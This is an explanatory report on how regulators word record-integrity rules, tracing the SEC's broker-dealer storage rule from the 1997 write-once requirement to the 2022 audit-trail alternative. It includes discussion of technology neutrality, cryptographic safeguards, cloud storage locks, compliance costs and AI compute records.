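# Prescriptive versus technology-neutral rules for record integrity in regulated industries

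## Record integrity rules and the kinds of wording they use

Regulators in many industries require firms to keep records of their activities, often for years, so that an examiner can later check whether the firm obeyed the law. Some regulators also specify how firms must protect those records from alteration. Their goal is record integrity, which means that a stored record is complete and unchanged since the firm first recorded it or, failing that, that anyone who checks it can see that it has changed.

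Regulators agree on that aim far more than on how to word it. Some specify a storage technology, while others describe a result that an examiner can test, state a broad duty, or refer firms to a technical standard. Much of the public argument over these choices has taken place in the United States, between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the broker-dealers it regulates (firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account). In 1997 the SEC amended its Rule 17a-4 to let broker-dealers keep records electronically, provided they used write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing a record during its retention period (how long the firm must keep it). In 2022 the SEC allowed an alternative.

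### Why it matters who can change a record

Broker-dealers have had to keep records for the SEC since 1939. The SEC's *Commission Guidance to Broker-Dealers on the Use of Electronic Storage Media* (2001) describes the requirements as a minimum, based on the records a prudent firm would keep in the normal course of business. The required records include order tickets, trade confirmations, customer account ledgers and daily trade logs, called blotters. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) calls preserved records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with the securities laws, including the rules against fraud.

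A regulated firm keeps the records that may be used as evidence against it. Suppose a regulator suspects that a broker has been putting its own orders ahead of its customers' orders. If the broker's staff can rewrite order tickets without leaving a trace, a set of tickets in the proper sequence proves very little, because an honest broker and a dishonest one would hand over the same set. A damning ticket would still count for something, since firms rarely forge evidence against themselves. But a firm that can edit its files will seldom leave such a ticket there, and if one does turn up, the firm's lawyers can point out that anybody with access might have changed it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures and swaps, recalled that its former write-once requirement existed to secure the "trustworthiness of documents" that it might use in investigations and put in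 evidence (CFTC, 2017).

A storage rule cannot apply to a record that a firm never made. In *SEC Record Storage Rule* (2003), a letter to the SEC, the Securities Industry Association, a trade body of more than 600 securities firms, called the rule "a non-issue for bad actors who do not keep records" and a heavy burden for everybody else. It added that people can tamper with a document before it reaches the archive. Both points are right and limit what any wording can achieve, but they are weaker as reasons to drop protection altogether. A missing ticket is itself a breach, and an examiner can often spot the gap by comparing the firm's files with those of the other side to the trade, whereas a skilfully altered ticket leaves no gap.

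### Four dangers

Records can be lost by accident, through fire, flood, a failed disk or careless deletion, and the usual remedy is a second copy stored somewhere else. The SEC required one when it let firms keep records on microfilm from 1970, and it kept the requirement for electronic records.

In an outside attack, an intruder alters, destroys or locks up the records. The firm is the victim and shares the regulator's goal, so the regulator can reasonably leave much of the protection to the firm's own security staff.

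Alteration by an employee is harder to guard against, because the employee has legitimate access and a private motive. The SEC (2014) brought an enforcement action against a former compliance officer at the broker-dealer Wells Fargo Advisors. Her job was to look for suspicious trading, and she allegedly altered a document about one of her own reviews before it went to SEC investigators. Employers usually want to catch such alterations, and passwords, approvals and access logs help them do so.

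Those same safeguards fail when the firm itself alters records, because the people who run the passwords and logs work for the managers who want the change. In 2003 the SEC cited broker-dealers' deletion of emails as proof that records needed protection, though "deletion" can mean anything from careless record-keeping to destruction ordered by managers.

The last two dangers can be hard to tell apart. According to the SEC's *Wells Fargo Advisors Admits Failing to Maintain Controls and Producing Altered Document* (2014), the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $5 million for failings that included weak controls against insider trading, slow production of documents, and giving the SEC an altered internal document about a compliance review. The firm gave the regulator false evidence regardless of who altered the document.

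### Preventing a change and detecting one

Safeguards can prevent changes to a record or make changes visible. Write-once storage prevents them. On the optical disks of the 1990s, a laser permanently burned a pattern into the disk surface. Later systems used rewritable disks with built-in code that blocked any change until the retention period ended, and the SEC accepted these systems in its 2003 release.

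The same release rejected systems that only detect changes. It gave the example of software that makes a "finger print" of each record from its contents. If someone edits the record, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the examiner knows that something is wrong. But this kind of system, called tamper-evident, cannot by itself restore the original. That is a serious objection for a regulator trying to reconstruct a trade, who needs to know what an altered order ticket said before the change.

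An audit trail addresses the objection without preventing changes or deletions. It is a time-stamped history of who or what created, changed or deleted a record, with enough detail to recreate the original. For example, staff can correct a customer's address in the live system, and the audit trail keeps the old address.

Prevention has its own weaknesses. The Securities Industry Association argued that a lock is worth little while there is "at least one engineer alive who knows how to override" it, but that is true of any lock and proves less than the association wanted. Its better argument was that an email starts on an ordinary server and moves to write-once storage later, so the storage may preserve a version that someone has already edited. A person can still throw away a write-once disk, but the SEC's 1997 rule also required firms to number their disks in series, which makes a missing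 one easier to notice.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Most modern methods of detection rest on three cryptographic tools.

A hash, or digest, is a short fixed-length value that software computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits whether the input is one line of text or a year of email. Change a single digit of the input and the output comes out entirely different, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file that gives the same value. An examiner who noted a file's hash in January can therefore recompute it in June and learn whether the file has changed, without having kept a copy. Much depends on where the January value sits. If it sits beside the file, whoever edits the file can compute a fresh hash and swap it in. A published digest deals with this: the firm hands a hash of its log to someone outside its control, and any later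 rewriting of the log will show. (Chains and trees of hashes allow one digest to cover millions of entries.)

To create a digital signature, the signer's software computes the record's hash and combines it with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that the record has not changed since. No one without the private key can forge the signature, but a firm that signs its own records can alter one and sign it again, and the new signature will pass the same check.

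To get a trusted timestamp, a firm sends a record's hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time and signs them together with the hash. The service never sees the record. The firm can later show that the record existed in exactly this form by that time, so it cannot write a record in June and pass it off as January's. It could still have stamped a false record in January, or stamped two versions and later presented whichever one it needed.

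### Four kinds of wording

The table gives one invented clause for each way of writing the duty. All of them concern the same imaginary order records.

| Kind of wording | Invented sample clause |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | "A firm must keep every order record on write-once storage for six years." |
| Testable outcome | "If anyone alters or deletes an order record within six years, the firm must be able to recreate the original within one business day of a request." |
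| General standard | "A firm must keep order records for six years in a way that ensures they remain authentic and reliable." |
| Referenced technical standard | "A firm must protect order records for six years by the methods in the current edition of Standard R-100 of the National Standards Board." |

These kinds of rule differ mainly in who chooses the technology and when. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator chooses it when drafting, and the choice stands until the rule is amended. Under a testable outcome, the firm chooses the technology and the regulator decides in advance what counts as success. Under a general standard, the firm initially decides both, and may learn only in an enforcement case whether the regulator or a court shares its view of "reliable". Under a referenced technical standard, a committee of specialists at a standards body chooses the technology, and can issue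 a new edition without a change to the law.

Economists have an older pair of terms for the first two. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, contrast "design standards", which prescribe a particular technology, with "performance standards", which describe the required output and let companies decide how to achieve it. They mostly favour performance standards, arguing that design standards date quickly and lock out competing products. But they acknowledge that a small company may have to guess how to meet a performance standard, whereas a design standard specifies what to buy, and that the regulator may spend more on checking. Where checking is difficult and failure would be very serious, as with nuclear power plants, they think a performance standard may be the wrong tool.

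Few real rules fit a single row of the table. GOBAREG's *Policy brief #1 on conditions for legitimate goal-based regulation*, from a research project on rules that set goals instead of means, notes that such rules rarely appear in pure form and that hybrids are often more appropriate. The SEC's rule is now a simple hybrid because it lets a broker-dealer use either write-once storage or an audit trail that meets a stated test.

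### What "technology-neutral" has meant

A technology-neutral rule is, roughly, one that does not favour a particular technology. People disagree about which rules qualify, partly because they mean different things by the phrase. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that advocates of technology neutrality used the term in several divergent senses, and questioned whether it was as desirable as commonly assumed. He wrote that legislators had reached their consensus in "an almost complete absence of any clear understanding" of the term.

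*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) distinguishes several meanings of technology neutrality in information and communications technology (ICT) law. Craig's *Technological Neutrality*, a chapter on Canadian copyright law, presents these meanings in three groups. In the first, which concerns purpose, neutrality means that the law should regulate the effects of what people do rather than the means, and that what holds offline should hold online. In the second, which concerns consequences, it means that a rule should not favour one technology over another or hold back new ones. In the third, which concerns legislative technique, it means that a statute should last without constant amendment, perhaps by leaving technical detail to lower-level rules, and that the people it binds should be able to understand it.

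The 1997 write-once rule meets this list only in part. The SEC (1997) presented it as setting standards "instead of specifying the type of storage technology", and it treated optical disk, optical tape and CD-ROM alike. In 2001 the SEC found the rule consistent with the technology-neutral requirements of a new federal law on electronic signatures, which barred agencies from requiring a specific technology when they interpreted the law. The Securities Industry Association replied that the government's own guidance on that law listed write-once storage as an example of a specific technology. It also complained that the SEC had never set a storage format for paper, in effect arguing that offline and online records deserve equal treatment. Both sides had a point, because the rule treated write-once products alike but excluded all other storage.

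Each later wording has led to the same dispute. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) says that the commission had meant the 1997 rule to be technology neutral, acknowledges that the optical disks of the time had influenced it, and offers the audit-trail alternative as part of a more neutral rule. The SEC also removed the word "computer" from a definition after an industry group warned that it might not stay neutral. Another trade group, the Financial Services Institute, still objected that the audit trail "is not 'technology-neutral'" and asked for something like the general standard that the CFTC had adopted in 2017 and had also described as neutral. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about what a rule requires from the label "technology-neutral" alone.

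Koops concludes that legislation should be abstract enough about technology to last, but concrete enough to give people legal certainty. These aims conflict, and he suggests several ways to reduce the conflict, including open-ended wording and multilevel legislation, which puts the abstract duty and the technical detail in separate texts.

### Compute records

The same choice of wording arises for a newer class of record, the compute records kept by compute operators, which are companies that run large facilities of AI chips for themselves or for customers. These records show who used how many chips, when, and for what kind of work. Operators need much of this information anyway for billing and scheduling. One entry might show that a single account ran 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days to train a model. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, which, multiplied by the chips' speed, gives an upper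 limit on the computation that went into the model.

A regulator might want such records because training a very large model ties up many chips for a long time, so an official could use them to estimate the scale of a project without seeing the model or its data. The official could also check a developer's statement about a training run, trace which customer was using a cluster when something went wrong, or find out whether a barred customer had obtained access. Entries for chips and hours are more reliable than entries for the kind of work, because an operator can count chips and hours directly but often has to rely on the customer's description or infer the kind of work from patterns of use.

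All four dangers apply here. When an operator rents chips to a customer, a regulator can check the operator's records against the customer's invoices unless the two companies are colluding, but there may be no second set of records when an operator trains its own models in its own buildings.

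## The write-once rule and the case for naming a technology

### From microfilm to optical disks

The SEC's write-once rule grew out of a request from the brokerage industry, which wanted something cheaper than microfilm. Under the original rules of 1939, a broker-dealer kept each record on paper for two years and on microfilm for the rest of the retention period. By 1970 many back offices ran on computers that could write to microfilm faster and much more cheaply than to paper, so the SEC let firms film their records immediately. In return, according to the SEC's 2001 guidance, firms had to keep equipment for reading the film, arrange the film so that staff could find any record at once, and store a second copy elsewhere. None of these conditions dealt with forgery, and the Securities Industry Association later pointed out that a firm could produce a replacement page and film that instead.

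The association first asked for electronic storage in 1991. A year later it asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, a promise by staff not to recommend enforcement against firms that act as the letter describes. The safeguards it proposed included storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. It estimated that dropping microfilm would save a medium-sized firm $250,000 a year and a large one more than $1.6 million. When firms complained about the rule, the SEC often reminded the industry of this early support. By 2003 the association was replying that support for a rule built around the technology of 1991 could "hardly be deemed relevant today".

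SEC staff agreed to the request on 18 June 1993. *SEC Permits Use of Optical Storage Technology for Records Retention* (1993), a notice to firms from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reproduces their letter. Most of the conditions followed the association's list. The association had admitted that manufacturers had not settled on a common format, so an inspector's equipment might be unable to read a firm's disks. The staff therefore required each firm to find a third party who could extract the records and would promise in writing to do so for the SEC. They also kept order tickets off the disks, because forged or altered handwritten entries are harder to spot in a scanned image.

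The following month the commission proposed to write similar terms into Rule 17a-4. Its draft covered only optical disks, which it described as using a laser to burn a pattern into a metallic film. The SEC received thirteen comment letters. Several writers objected that this described only one method, ablative writing, and that other lasers recorded information without necessarily burning anything. Others wanted the SEC to allow optical tape, which held more data and, in the association's view, guarded equally well against erasure. In February 1996, with the rule still unfinished, the association wrote again to ask whether a CD-ROM counted as an optical disk. The draft described one technology so exactly that it seemed to exclude similar ones that did the same job.

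### The 1997 text

The SEC adopted the final rule in February 1997. It covered "any digital storage medium or system" that met a list of conditions. The central condition required the medium to "preserve the records exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". The others mostly concerned finding, reading and accounting for the records.

| Condition | What the firm had to do | Purpose |
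|---|---|---|
| Write-once format | Keep the records only on storage that prevents rewriting and erasure | Examiners see the information as the firm first entered it |
| Automatic verification | Use a system that checks the quality and accuracy of the recording process | A bad copy comes to light early |
| Serial numbers and dates | Number every original and duplicate unit, such as a disk, and date its contents for the retention period | Examiners can tell the order of the records and which unit holds them |
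| Duplicate copy | Store a second copy separately, on any medium that the rule allowed | Records survive the loss of one copy |
| Index | Index both copies, and store a duplicate index separately | Staff and examiners can find one record among many |
| Audit system | Account for who entered records and who made changes, and keep the results as long as the records | A named person answers for each entry |
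| Outside access | Keep file formats and other access information available or in escrow, and have a third party promise to retrieve records | Examiners can read the records if the firm closes or refuses to help |

The SEC loosened some of these terms in response to public comments. It had first wanted the audit system to cover all access to the records, but the final rule covered only entries and additions, so a clerk who opened a file without being able to alter it left no entry. This requirement was much narrower than the 2022 audit trail because nobody had to be able to recreate an original from it, since the write-once disk already held the original. The SEC also dropped its resistance to handwritten records, reasoning that microfilm had carried them since 1970 without much trouble and that many larger firms no longer wrote order tickets. It warned that it might reconsider if forgeries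 became harder to detect.

A firm also had to notify its examining authority, the self-regulatory body that inspects it, before it began using the storage. With the notice, it had to provide a representation that the storage met the conditions, made by the firm, the vendor, or another third party with suitable expertise. The SEC did not test or approve products.

### How neutral the rule was

In 1997 the SEC said it was setting standards, not specifying a technology. That was accurate for write-once technologies. The commission listed six other recording methods, including phase-change and magneto-optic, that already came in write-once versions, and it accepted anything that met the conditions.

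The notice condition, however, favoured optical disks. A firm that chose them, including CD-ROMs, could notify its examining authority at any time before it started using them, while a firm that chose another medium had to give 90 days' notice. *SEC rule changes*, a KMWorld trade article published after the rule took effect, said the amendment still "effectively limits a broker/dealer's choice to optical imaging" because of the write-once condition.

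Much of the disagreement comes from how people describe the result the regulator wants. If the aim is that a record never changes, then "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" is itself a result, which a firm may achieve with any device that works. The SEC (2022) still took this view when it added the audit-trail alternative, saying that the write-once requirement also had a "specific and testable outcome". If the aim is that an examiner can always get the original, write-once storage is one design among several, and a rule that requires it is prescriptive. This second aim is closer to what examiners need, because a change does them little harm if they can still see the earlier version. By that standard, the 1997 rule prescribed a design, though it specified only a property of storage and not a brand or device.

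In its 2001 guidance, the SEC found that the write-once rule was technology-neutral. It also argued that even if the rule did require a specific technology, the law on electronic signatures would permit it under an exception for performance standards that served an important government objective.

### How write-once storage works

On the disks that SEC staff approved in 1993, each bit of data had its own spot on a reflective surface. A hot laser recorded an "on" bit by permanently changing how the spot reflected light, and left the spot alone for an "off" bit. A weaker laser read the disk by detecting the differences in reflection. SEC staff described the medium as non-alterable, but they also wrote, more cautiously, that nobody could modify or remove the information "without detection". A laser could still burn a spot that had been left blank. The protection did not depend on a password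 or on a setting that someone had to choose correctly, and it lasted as long as the disk, whose life KMWorld put at 20 years.

Computers can rewrite magnetic disks repeatedly, so the systems that the SEC accepted in May 2003 used "integrated hardware and software control codes" to lock each record. One method was to store an expiry date with each record, and the firm could delete the record and reuse the space after that date. The SEC allowed the lock to end because firms did not have to keep records beyond their retention periods. It did not accept passwords, approval procedures or other controls that only reduced the risk of someone changing a record.

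The word "hardware" left firms unsure whether a system that relied entirely on software could qualify. The SEC settled the question only in 2019, in a release on dealers in security-based swaps, which are derivatives tied to particular securities. It confirmed that a software system would qualify if it prevented overwriting, erasure and alteration for the required period. In the same release, the SEC decided not to require write-once storage for swap dealers that were not also broker-dealers, because their existing systems might not meet the requirement and replacements could cost a great deal.

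A software lock, unlike a burned disk, depends on who controls the settings and on the system clock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the documentation for a feature of Amazon's cloud storage service, shows both. Suppose a broker-dealer stores its trade blotter for 1 June 2026 with a six-year lock. The service saves the date 1 June 2032 with the file and does not allow that version to be deleted or overwritten until then. Staff can still upload a corrected blotter under the same name, and the service keeps both versions. They can also send an ordinary delete command, which reports success but only places a marker on top of the locked file. An examiner who looked only at the current version might therefore see the correction, or no file at all, even though the service still holds the original.

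Object Lock has two modes, and the firm's choice determines whether anyone can shorten the lock. In compliance mode no user can delete the version, shorten its retention period or change the mode, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. The only way to delete the version early is to delete the entire AWS account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. Amazon's web console sends the override request automatically, so their delete commands succeed there. The systems that the SEC accepted in 2003 ran on code that nobody could switch off, so governance mode probably does not meet the write-once requirement, although a firm that had turned on Object Lock could easily believe that it complied.

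Even in compliance mode, a person can set too short a retention period when first locking a record. A storage area may have a default of six years, but a period set on an individual file overrides it, so a careless or dishonest employee could upload a file locked for only one day. Firms can prevent this by setting a minimum period for the whole area. The SEC anticipated the general problem in 2003, when it said that senior management should approve the configuration and advised firms to retain permanently any record without a stated period. It also warned that a subpoena could oblige firms to keep a record after its normal period had run out. For such cases AWS provides a "legal hold", which has no end date, but anyone with permission to place a hold can also remove it.

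The date lock also depends on a clock to determine when it expires. AWS calculates default retention from the time its own service created the file, so the customer does not supply the starting time. A firm that runs write-once software on its own machines may control the clock as well as the files. If an administrator could move that clock forward by six years, every six-year lock would appear to have expired, unless the software guarded against this. Neither the 1997 conditions nor the 2003 interpretation mentions this danger. The 1997 rule did not need to, because a burned pattern stays on the disk whatever the date.

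### The case for a named technology

The main attraction of a rule like this is that a firm can tell whether it complies before any dispute arises. In 2022 the SEC described both its write-once and audit-trail requirements as a "bright line", in contrast to the CFTC's duty to have appropriate systems and controls. An examiner can ask where a firm keeps its order tickets and check whether the storage blocks deletion. The answer is yes or no and does not vary between examiners, unlike the answer to whether a system is "reliable".

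Maxwell and Bourreau point out that small companies may have to guess how to meet a performance standard, and this applies to much of the industry. The SEC counted 3,508 registered broker-dealers at the end of 2021, and 1,589 of them had total assets of less than $1 million. The owner of such a firm probably can't weigh hashing against access controls or defend that choice to a government lawyer. Under a write-once rule, the owner needs to buy storage with the right lock, turn the lock on and set the retention period.

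The Securities Industry Association drew the opposite conclusion about small firms. Under its 2003 compromise proposal, larger firms might have to say whether their systems had a feature for protecting integrity, while smaller firms could comply through written procedures alone because the technology was too expensive for them. This was a reasonable concern at the time. KMWorld reported that optical systems needed a large initial investment and that ready-made products often did not suit broker-dealers, who then had to pay for customisation. The argument is much weaker now that a write-once lock is a setting in a general-purpose storage service. In 2022 the SEC expected only about 80 of the 2,654 firms with less than $10 million in assets to build a system around the new audit-trail alternative, which fits this view. Habit could explain that as well as preference, and some of these firms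 still use microfilm or paper.

Vendors can also design products to meet a fixed requirement, and specialists can check whether they do. AWS reports that Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, has assessed Object Lock for use under the SEC's rule. Every customer of the product can use that one assessment, whereas under a general standard each firm might have to commission its own. The assessment covers what the product can do but does not show whether a particular firm chose compliance mode, so it reduces the examiner's work without replacing it.

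Finally, a lock prevents changes instead of only revealing them, so it preserves the original even if nobody is checking. The SEC justified its rule in 2001 by citing enforcement cases in which brokers' employees had changed or destroyed order tickets and other transaction records, either to shift the firm's losses onto customers or to hide fraud. A locked copy of the first ticket would have defeated such a scheme even if nobody suspected it. The Securities Industry Association replied that neither of the cases the SEC cited depended on the storage medium. Its point that documents can be tampered with before they reach the archive is fair, but it applies only to the time between creating a record and locking it. If a ticket was locked on the day of a March trade, an employee who learns in April that the trade lost money can no longer alter it.

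### Static copies and second systems

In 2003 the industry complained mainly about optical disks. Firms kept them in "jukeboxes", and the largest held 250 or more disks but could read only six at a time, so roughly 2 per cent of the archive was available at any moment. One firm with 3,200 email accounts told the association that writing a day's email took 25 minutes on optical disk and one second on its other storage, a 1,500-fold difference. Another member reported only a tenfold difference. Both firms found the disks slow, but their figures are too far apart to establish how slow. Firms that needed to give more than a few people access to the data also kept a copy on other storage.

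In May 2003, less than three months after the association's letter, the SEC issued an interpretation that allowed magnetic disks, which resolved much of this complaint. The association had written that the SEC would not solve the problem by trying to "stretch existing rule language" to cover particular companies' storage devices, and had asked for a rule about document integrity rather than storage technology. Nineteen years later, the SEC acknowledged that some broker-dealers still ran separate systems for write-once storage, despite both of its interpretations.

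A broker-dealer's working database changes with every trade. A purchase of 100 shares, for example, changes the customer's cash balance and holdings. The firm cannot lock these live figures against change, so it periodically exports a copy to locked storage. Firms described these copies to SEC staff as static "snapshots", harder to search than the live system and of little use in running the business. Several trade associations told the SEC in a 2017 petition that firms also could not easily restart operations from the copies after a disaster. In her November 2021 statement *Worms and Dinosaurs*, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce called the rule a dinosaur and objected to making firms maintain a "wholly separate, redundant, ossified recordkeeping system" of questionable benefit and great cost.

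The SEC admitted that it had no data on how many broker-dealers kept separate systems, so the extent of the duplication is unknown. It relied on staff conversations, the petition and letters from firms that wanted the rule changed. These sources had an interest in the answer, but their descriptions agree with one another, and the mismatch between a changing database and an unchanging archive exists regardless of who reports it.

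The write-once rule also caused problems for corporate groups. In 2003 the SEC required broker-dealers to use write-once storage, but not investment advisers, mutual funds or, even after the destruction of documents in the Enron affair, auditors. The Federal Reserve had declined to set storage rules for the banks it regulates. A group with a bank, a fund business and a brokerage therefore had to run different storage systems or extend write-once storage to companies that were not required to use it. In its 2001 defence of the rule, the SEC stressed the importance of brokers, noting that the number of securities accounts had risen from about 35 million in 1990 to 82 million in 1999. That is a reason to protect brokers' records, but not a reason to give mutual funds' records less protection.

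The best reply to the complaint about duplication is that the second copy is useful because nobody works on it. Staff correct, merge and overwrite records in a live system all day, and a dishonest manager has many ways to hide a change among those edits. An untouched copy gives an examiner something to compare with the live version. SEC staff normally asked for records from the business system but said they would turn to the write-once copy if they suspected alteration. But a system that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. If an export leaves out one branch office's trades, the gap may come to light only during an investigation. The SEC expected that firms that moved to a single system might spend some of the savings on improving it and end up with more reliable records.

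The objection is stronger for some records than for others. Sent emails, signed contracts and trade confirmations do not change, so locking them interferes with nothing. An account ledger changes constantly, so a firm can lock only a copy of it. The 1997 rule treated all of these records alike. In 2022 the SEC kept write-once storage as an option beside the audit trail and let firms use each for different records. It suggested write-once storage for emails and for older records that firms already held in that form, and confirmed that its 2003 and 2019 interpretations still applied to firms that chose it. It did not expect any broker-dealer to build a new write-once system.

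## The 2022 audit-trail alternative and the case for a testable outcome

In November 2017 five trade associations petitioned the SEC to replace the write-once requirement with a general standard like the one the CFTC had adopted that May. The petitioners included SIFMA (2017), the successor to the Securities Industry Association. They also asked the SEC to end the requirements to notify examiners in advance, keep an audit system for entries, and have a third party promise to retrieve records.

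The SEC gave them part of this. It proposed an audit-trail alternative in November 2021 and adopted it on 12 October 2022, and broker-dealers had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023. It ended the notice requirement, reasoning that examiners now had plenty of experience with electronic storage, and kept the audit system requirement only for firms that stay with write-once storage. It had proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the firm, but some commenters valued an outside route to the records, so the final rule lets each firm choose either.

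### What the trail must contain

A firm that keeps electronic records must now either use write-once storage or preserve each record with "a complete time-stamped audit trail" for the whole retention period. The rule lists four things the trail must include, and an invented order ticket shows how they fit together.

| Time | Who or what acted | Action | What the trail keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:02 | Order system | Creates a ticket to buy 500 shares for customer A | The whole ticket |
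| 9 March, 16:45 | User 417 | Changes customer A to customer B | The old value, "customer A" |
| 9 April, 09:10 | User 417 | Deletes the ticket | The ticket as it stood |

The first element is every modification or deletion of all or part of the record, which covers the second and third rows. The second is the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record. The third is the identity of the individual who acted, "if applicable". The fourth is any other information needed to keep the record authentic and reliable and to recreate the original.

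To recover the original ticket, an examiner undoes the deletion and then changes customer B back to customer A. Without the last column, the examiner would know that user 417 had changed the ticket on 9 March but not what the ticket contained before. The fourth element requires the firm to keep the information in that column but lets the firm decide how.

The wording of the second and third elements partly reflects a comment from National Regulatory Services, a compliance firm, which told the SEC that systems often log a user's identifier instead of a name and that software often makes the change. The SEC had proposed to require the time of "operator entries" and the identity of an individual for every action. In the final rule it dropped the reference to operators, so the trail covers both automated and human actions, and it confirmed that an identifier is enough. The first row of the table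 therefore complies without naming anyone. This is sensible for a ticket that a trading system generates. It is less satisfactory if an employee writes a script that edits 2,000 tickets overnight under a system account, because the trail might then show only the account and not the employee.

### Where the trail begins

RegEd, a compliance software vendor, asked the SEC when the audit trail has to start, using a trade blotter as an example. A broker-dealer's system may update the information behind the blotter with each purchase, sale or delivery. If every update counted as a change to a record, a firm with 50,000 trades in a day would need a trail for 50,000 versions of one blotter.

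The SEC answered that the trail applies to the records its rules already require, and that for blotters the required record is an itemised daily one. A firm therefore needs a trail for the finished daily record, but not for each version of the information during the day. If a clerk corrects a price on the blotter the next morning, the trail must show the correction and allow the firm to recreate the earlier version. RegEd had also asked about a draft blotter that never becomes an official record, and by the same logic the trail does not cover it.

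This leaves a few hours in which someone could alter the blotter information without the rule requiring any record of the change. Broker-dealers must also keep a separate memorandum of each order and each trade, which limits this risk because an altered blotter would no longer match them. Like write-once storage, the audit trail cannot protect a record before it exists in its final form.

To clarify the requirement, the SEC deleted the words "and interim iterations" from its proposal, which would have required firms to be able to recreate both the original and interim iterations of a record. SIFMA had warned that systems could not always reproduce every version of a record that had changed several times, and American Funds Distributors, a fund company's brokerage arm, had suggested that a log of changes should be enough. Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022),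 a law firm's client alert published three weeks after the vote, still said firms had to be able to recreate interim iterations.

The deletion matters less for finished records than for drafts. The trail must still include all modifications, so a firm that logs the old value each time can usually rebuild every version in between. However, it no longer has an express duty to do so. Suppose a firm keeps the original ticket and a list of the time and user of each later edit, but not the values. It can produce the original, but it is debatable whether it has recorded "all modifications."

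### The conditions around the trail

The SEC also changed its definition of an electronic recordkeeping system. The proposal had described a system that "requires a computer to access the records". SIFMA objected that the word "computer" might not stay technology-neutral, and Amazon's cloud business agreed. The final definition instead refers to a digital format that lets people view and download the records. As it did on a larger scale with the audit trail, the SEC replaced a named technology with a description of what an examiner needs to be able to do.

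Other conditions apply whichever method the firm chooses. The system must automatically verify that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. It must be able to export a record and any audit trail both in human-readable form and in a common electronic format, so that an examiner can sort and search thousands of entries. It must also have a backup or another way to keep the records available. The rule still requires storage units to be numbered in series "if applicable", and the SEC explained that this now concerns only optical disks.

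A company that holds a broker-dealer's records normally has to promise the SEC that it will hand them over. Cloud providers said they could not promise this because they own the servers but their customers control the system and access to it. The SEC now accepts a narrower promise from them, to help officials reach the records and not obstruct their access, if the broker-dealer can open the records without the provider's help. The SEC estimated that about 500 broker-dealers would need this promise from five providers.

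The amendment tightened the rules for dealers in security-based swaps that are neither broker-dealers nor supervised by a banking regulator. These dealers already had to meet some conditions for electronic storage, but they did not need write-once storage or an audit trail. They must now use one or the other. An analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, called the amendments "far from ideal" mainly for this reason. By the SEC's count, the change affected two firms.

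### The argument for an outcome

The SEC reasoned that a system could serve the purpose of write-once storage without blocking changes, as long as it could always reproduce the original. It therefore required a system to achieve a "specific and testable outcome", the ability to produce changed or deleted records in their original form. The SEC thought a general duty to have appropriate controls contained no such test.

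An examiner could run the test in an afternoon by having a clerk enter a dummy order ticket, change the price and delete it, then asking for the ticket as first entered. The system passes if it returns that ticket. A pass shows only that the trail was working that day, but it is a firmer answer than an opinion about whether a firm's controls are appropriate.

Firms can also choose how to achieve the outcome. One firm might store every version of a record in full. Another might store the first version and a list of changes, and a third might record only events, such as trades and corrections, and calculate each customer's current balance from them. All three designs can reproduce the original record. A rule that prescribed one of them would have excluded the other two, which might have become cheaper within a few years.

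Most importantly for the industry, a working business system can achieve the outcome. An audit trail records changes in the live ledger itself, so the firm needs no exported copy. RegEd told the SEC that vendors typically kept such logs already. The SEC thought that most firms with at least $10 million in assets had systems that met the requirement or could be configured to meet it.

The SEC considered requiring every firm to switch to audit trails but decided against it because small and medium-sized firms with working write-once systems would have borne a disproportionate share of the cost. An outcome rule costs least for a firm that already has a capable system and someone who understands it. A firm with neither may prefer to keep its existing system.

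### What the SEC expected it to cost

The SEC's estimates favour the audit trail by a wide margin.

| System | Cost to build | Cost per year | Firms expected to build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once, large firm | $10 million | $1.2 million | 0 |
| Audit trail, large firm | $1 million | $120,000 | 20 |
| Backup for the audit trail, large firm | $250,000 | $30,000 | 20 |
| Audit trail, smaller firm | $100,000 | $12,000 | 80 |
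| Backup for the audit trail, smaller firm | $25,000 | $3,000 | 80 |

Together, the 100 or so firms that the SEC expected to build new systems would spend $35 million at the start and $4.2 million a year.

The trade associations, which wanted the SEC to abolish the write-once requirement, supplied the cost figures for it in their May 2018 addendum. The SEC adopted those figures as its own estimate. For the audit trail, it relied on industry feedback that the cost would be substantially lower, and settled on exactly a tenth. It then put smaller firms at a tenth of that. Costs rarely differ by exact factors of ten, so the table is better read as assumptions than as measurements.

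It is easier to believe that write-once storage cost more than an audit trail than to believe the size of the estimated gap. Even if the petitioners had overstated the cost of write-once storage fivefold, a large firm would still have paid $2 million to build it, twice the estimate for an audit trail. Firms that gave the SEC their own experience described the same pattern. The brokerage LPL Financial said that its write-once system was expensive to build and maintain and that it used the system only to comply with the rule. Sidley's *SEC Announces Long-Awaited Updates to Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021), a law firm's note on the proposal, suggests that brokers missed much of the fall in storage prices because write-once storage was not standard in the industry. That explanation is weaker now that cloud services offer write-once locks.

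The $10 million is also the price of a purchase that the SEC expected no firm to make. A large firm that already has a write-once archive has spent that money and can save only the running cost. On the SEC's figures, it would pay $1.25 million for an audit-trail system with a backup and save $1.05 million a year, recovering the outlay in about 14 months. In practice the savings would arrive more slowly, because the firm has to keep the old archive open until the records in it expire, unless it moves them. Firms must keep blotters and ledgers for six years.

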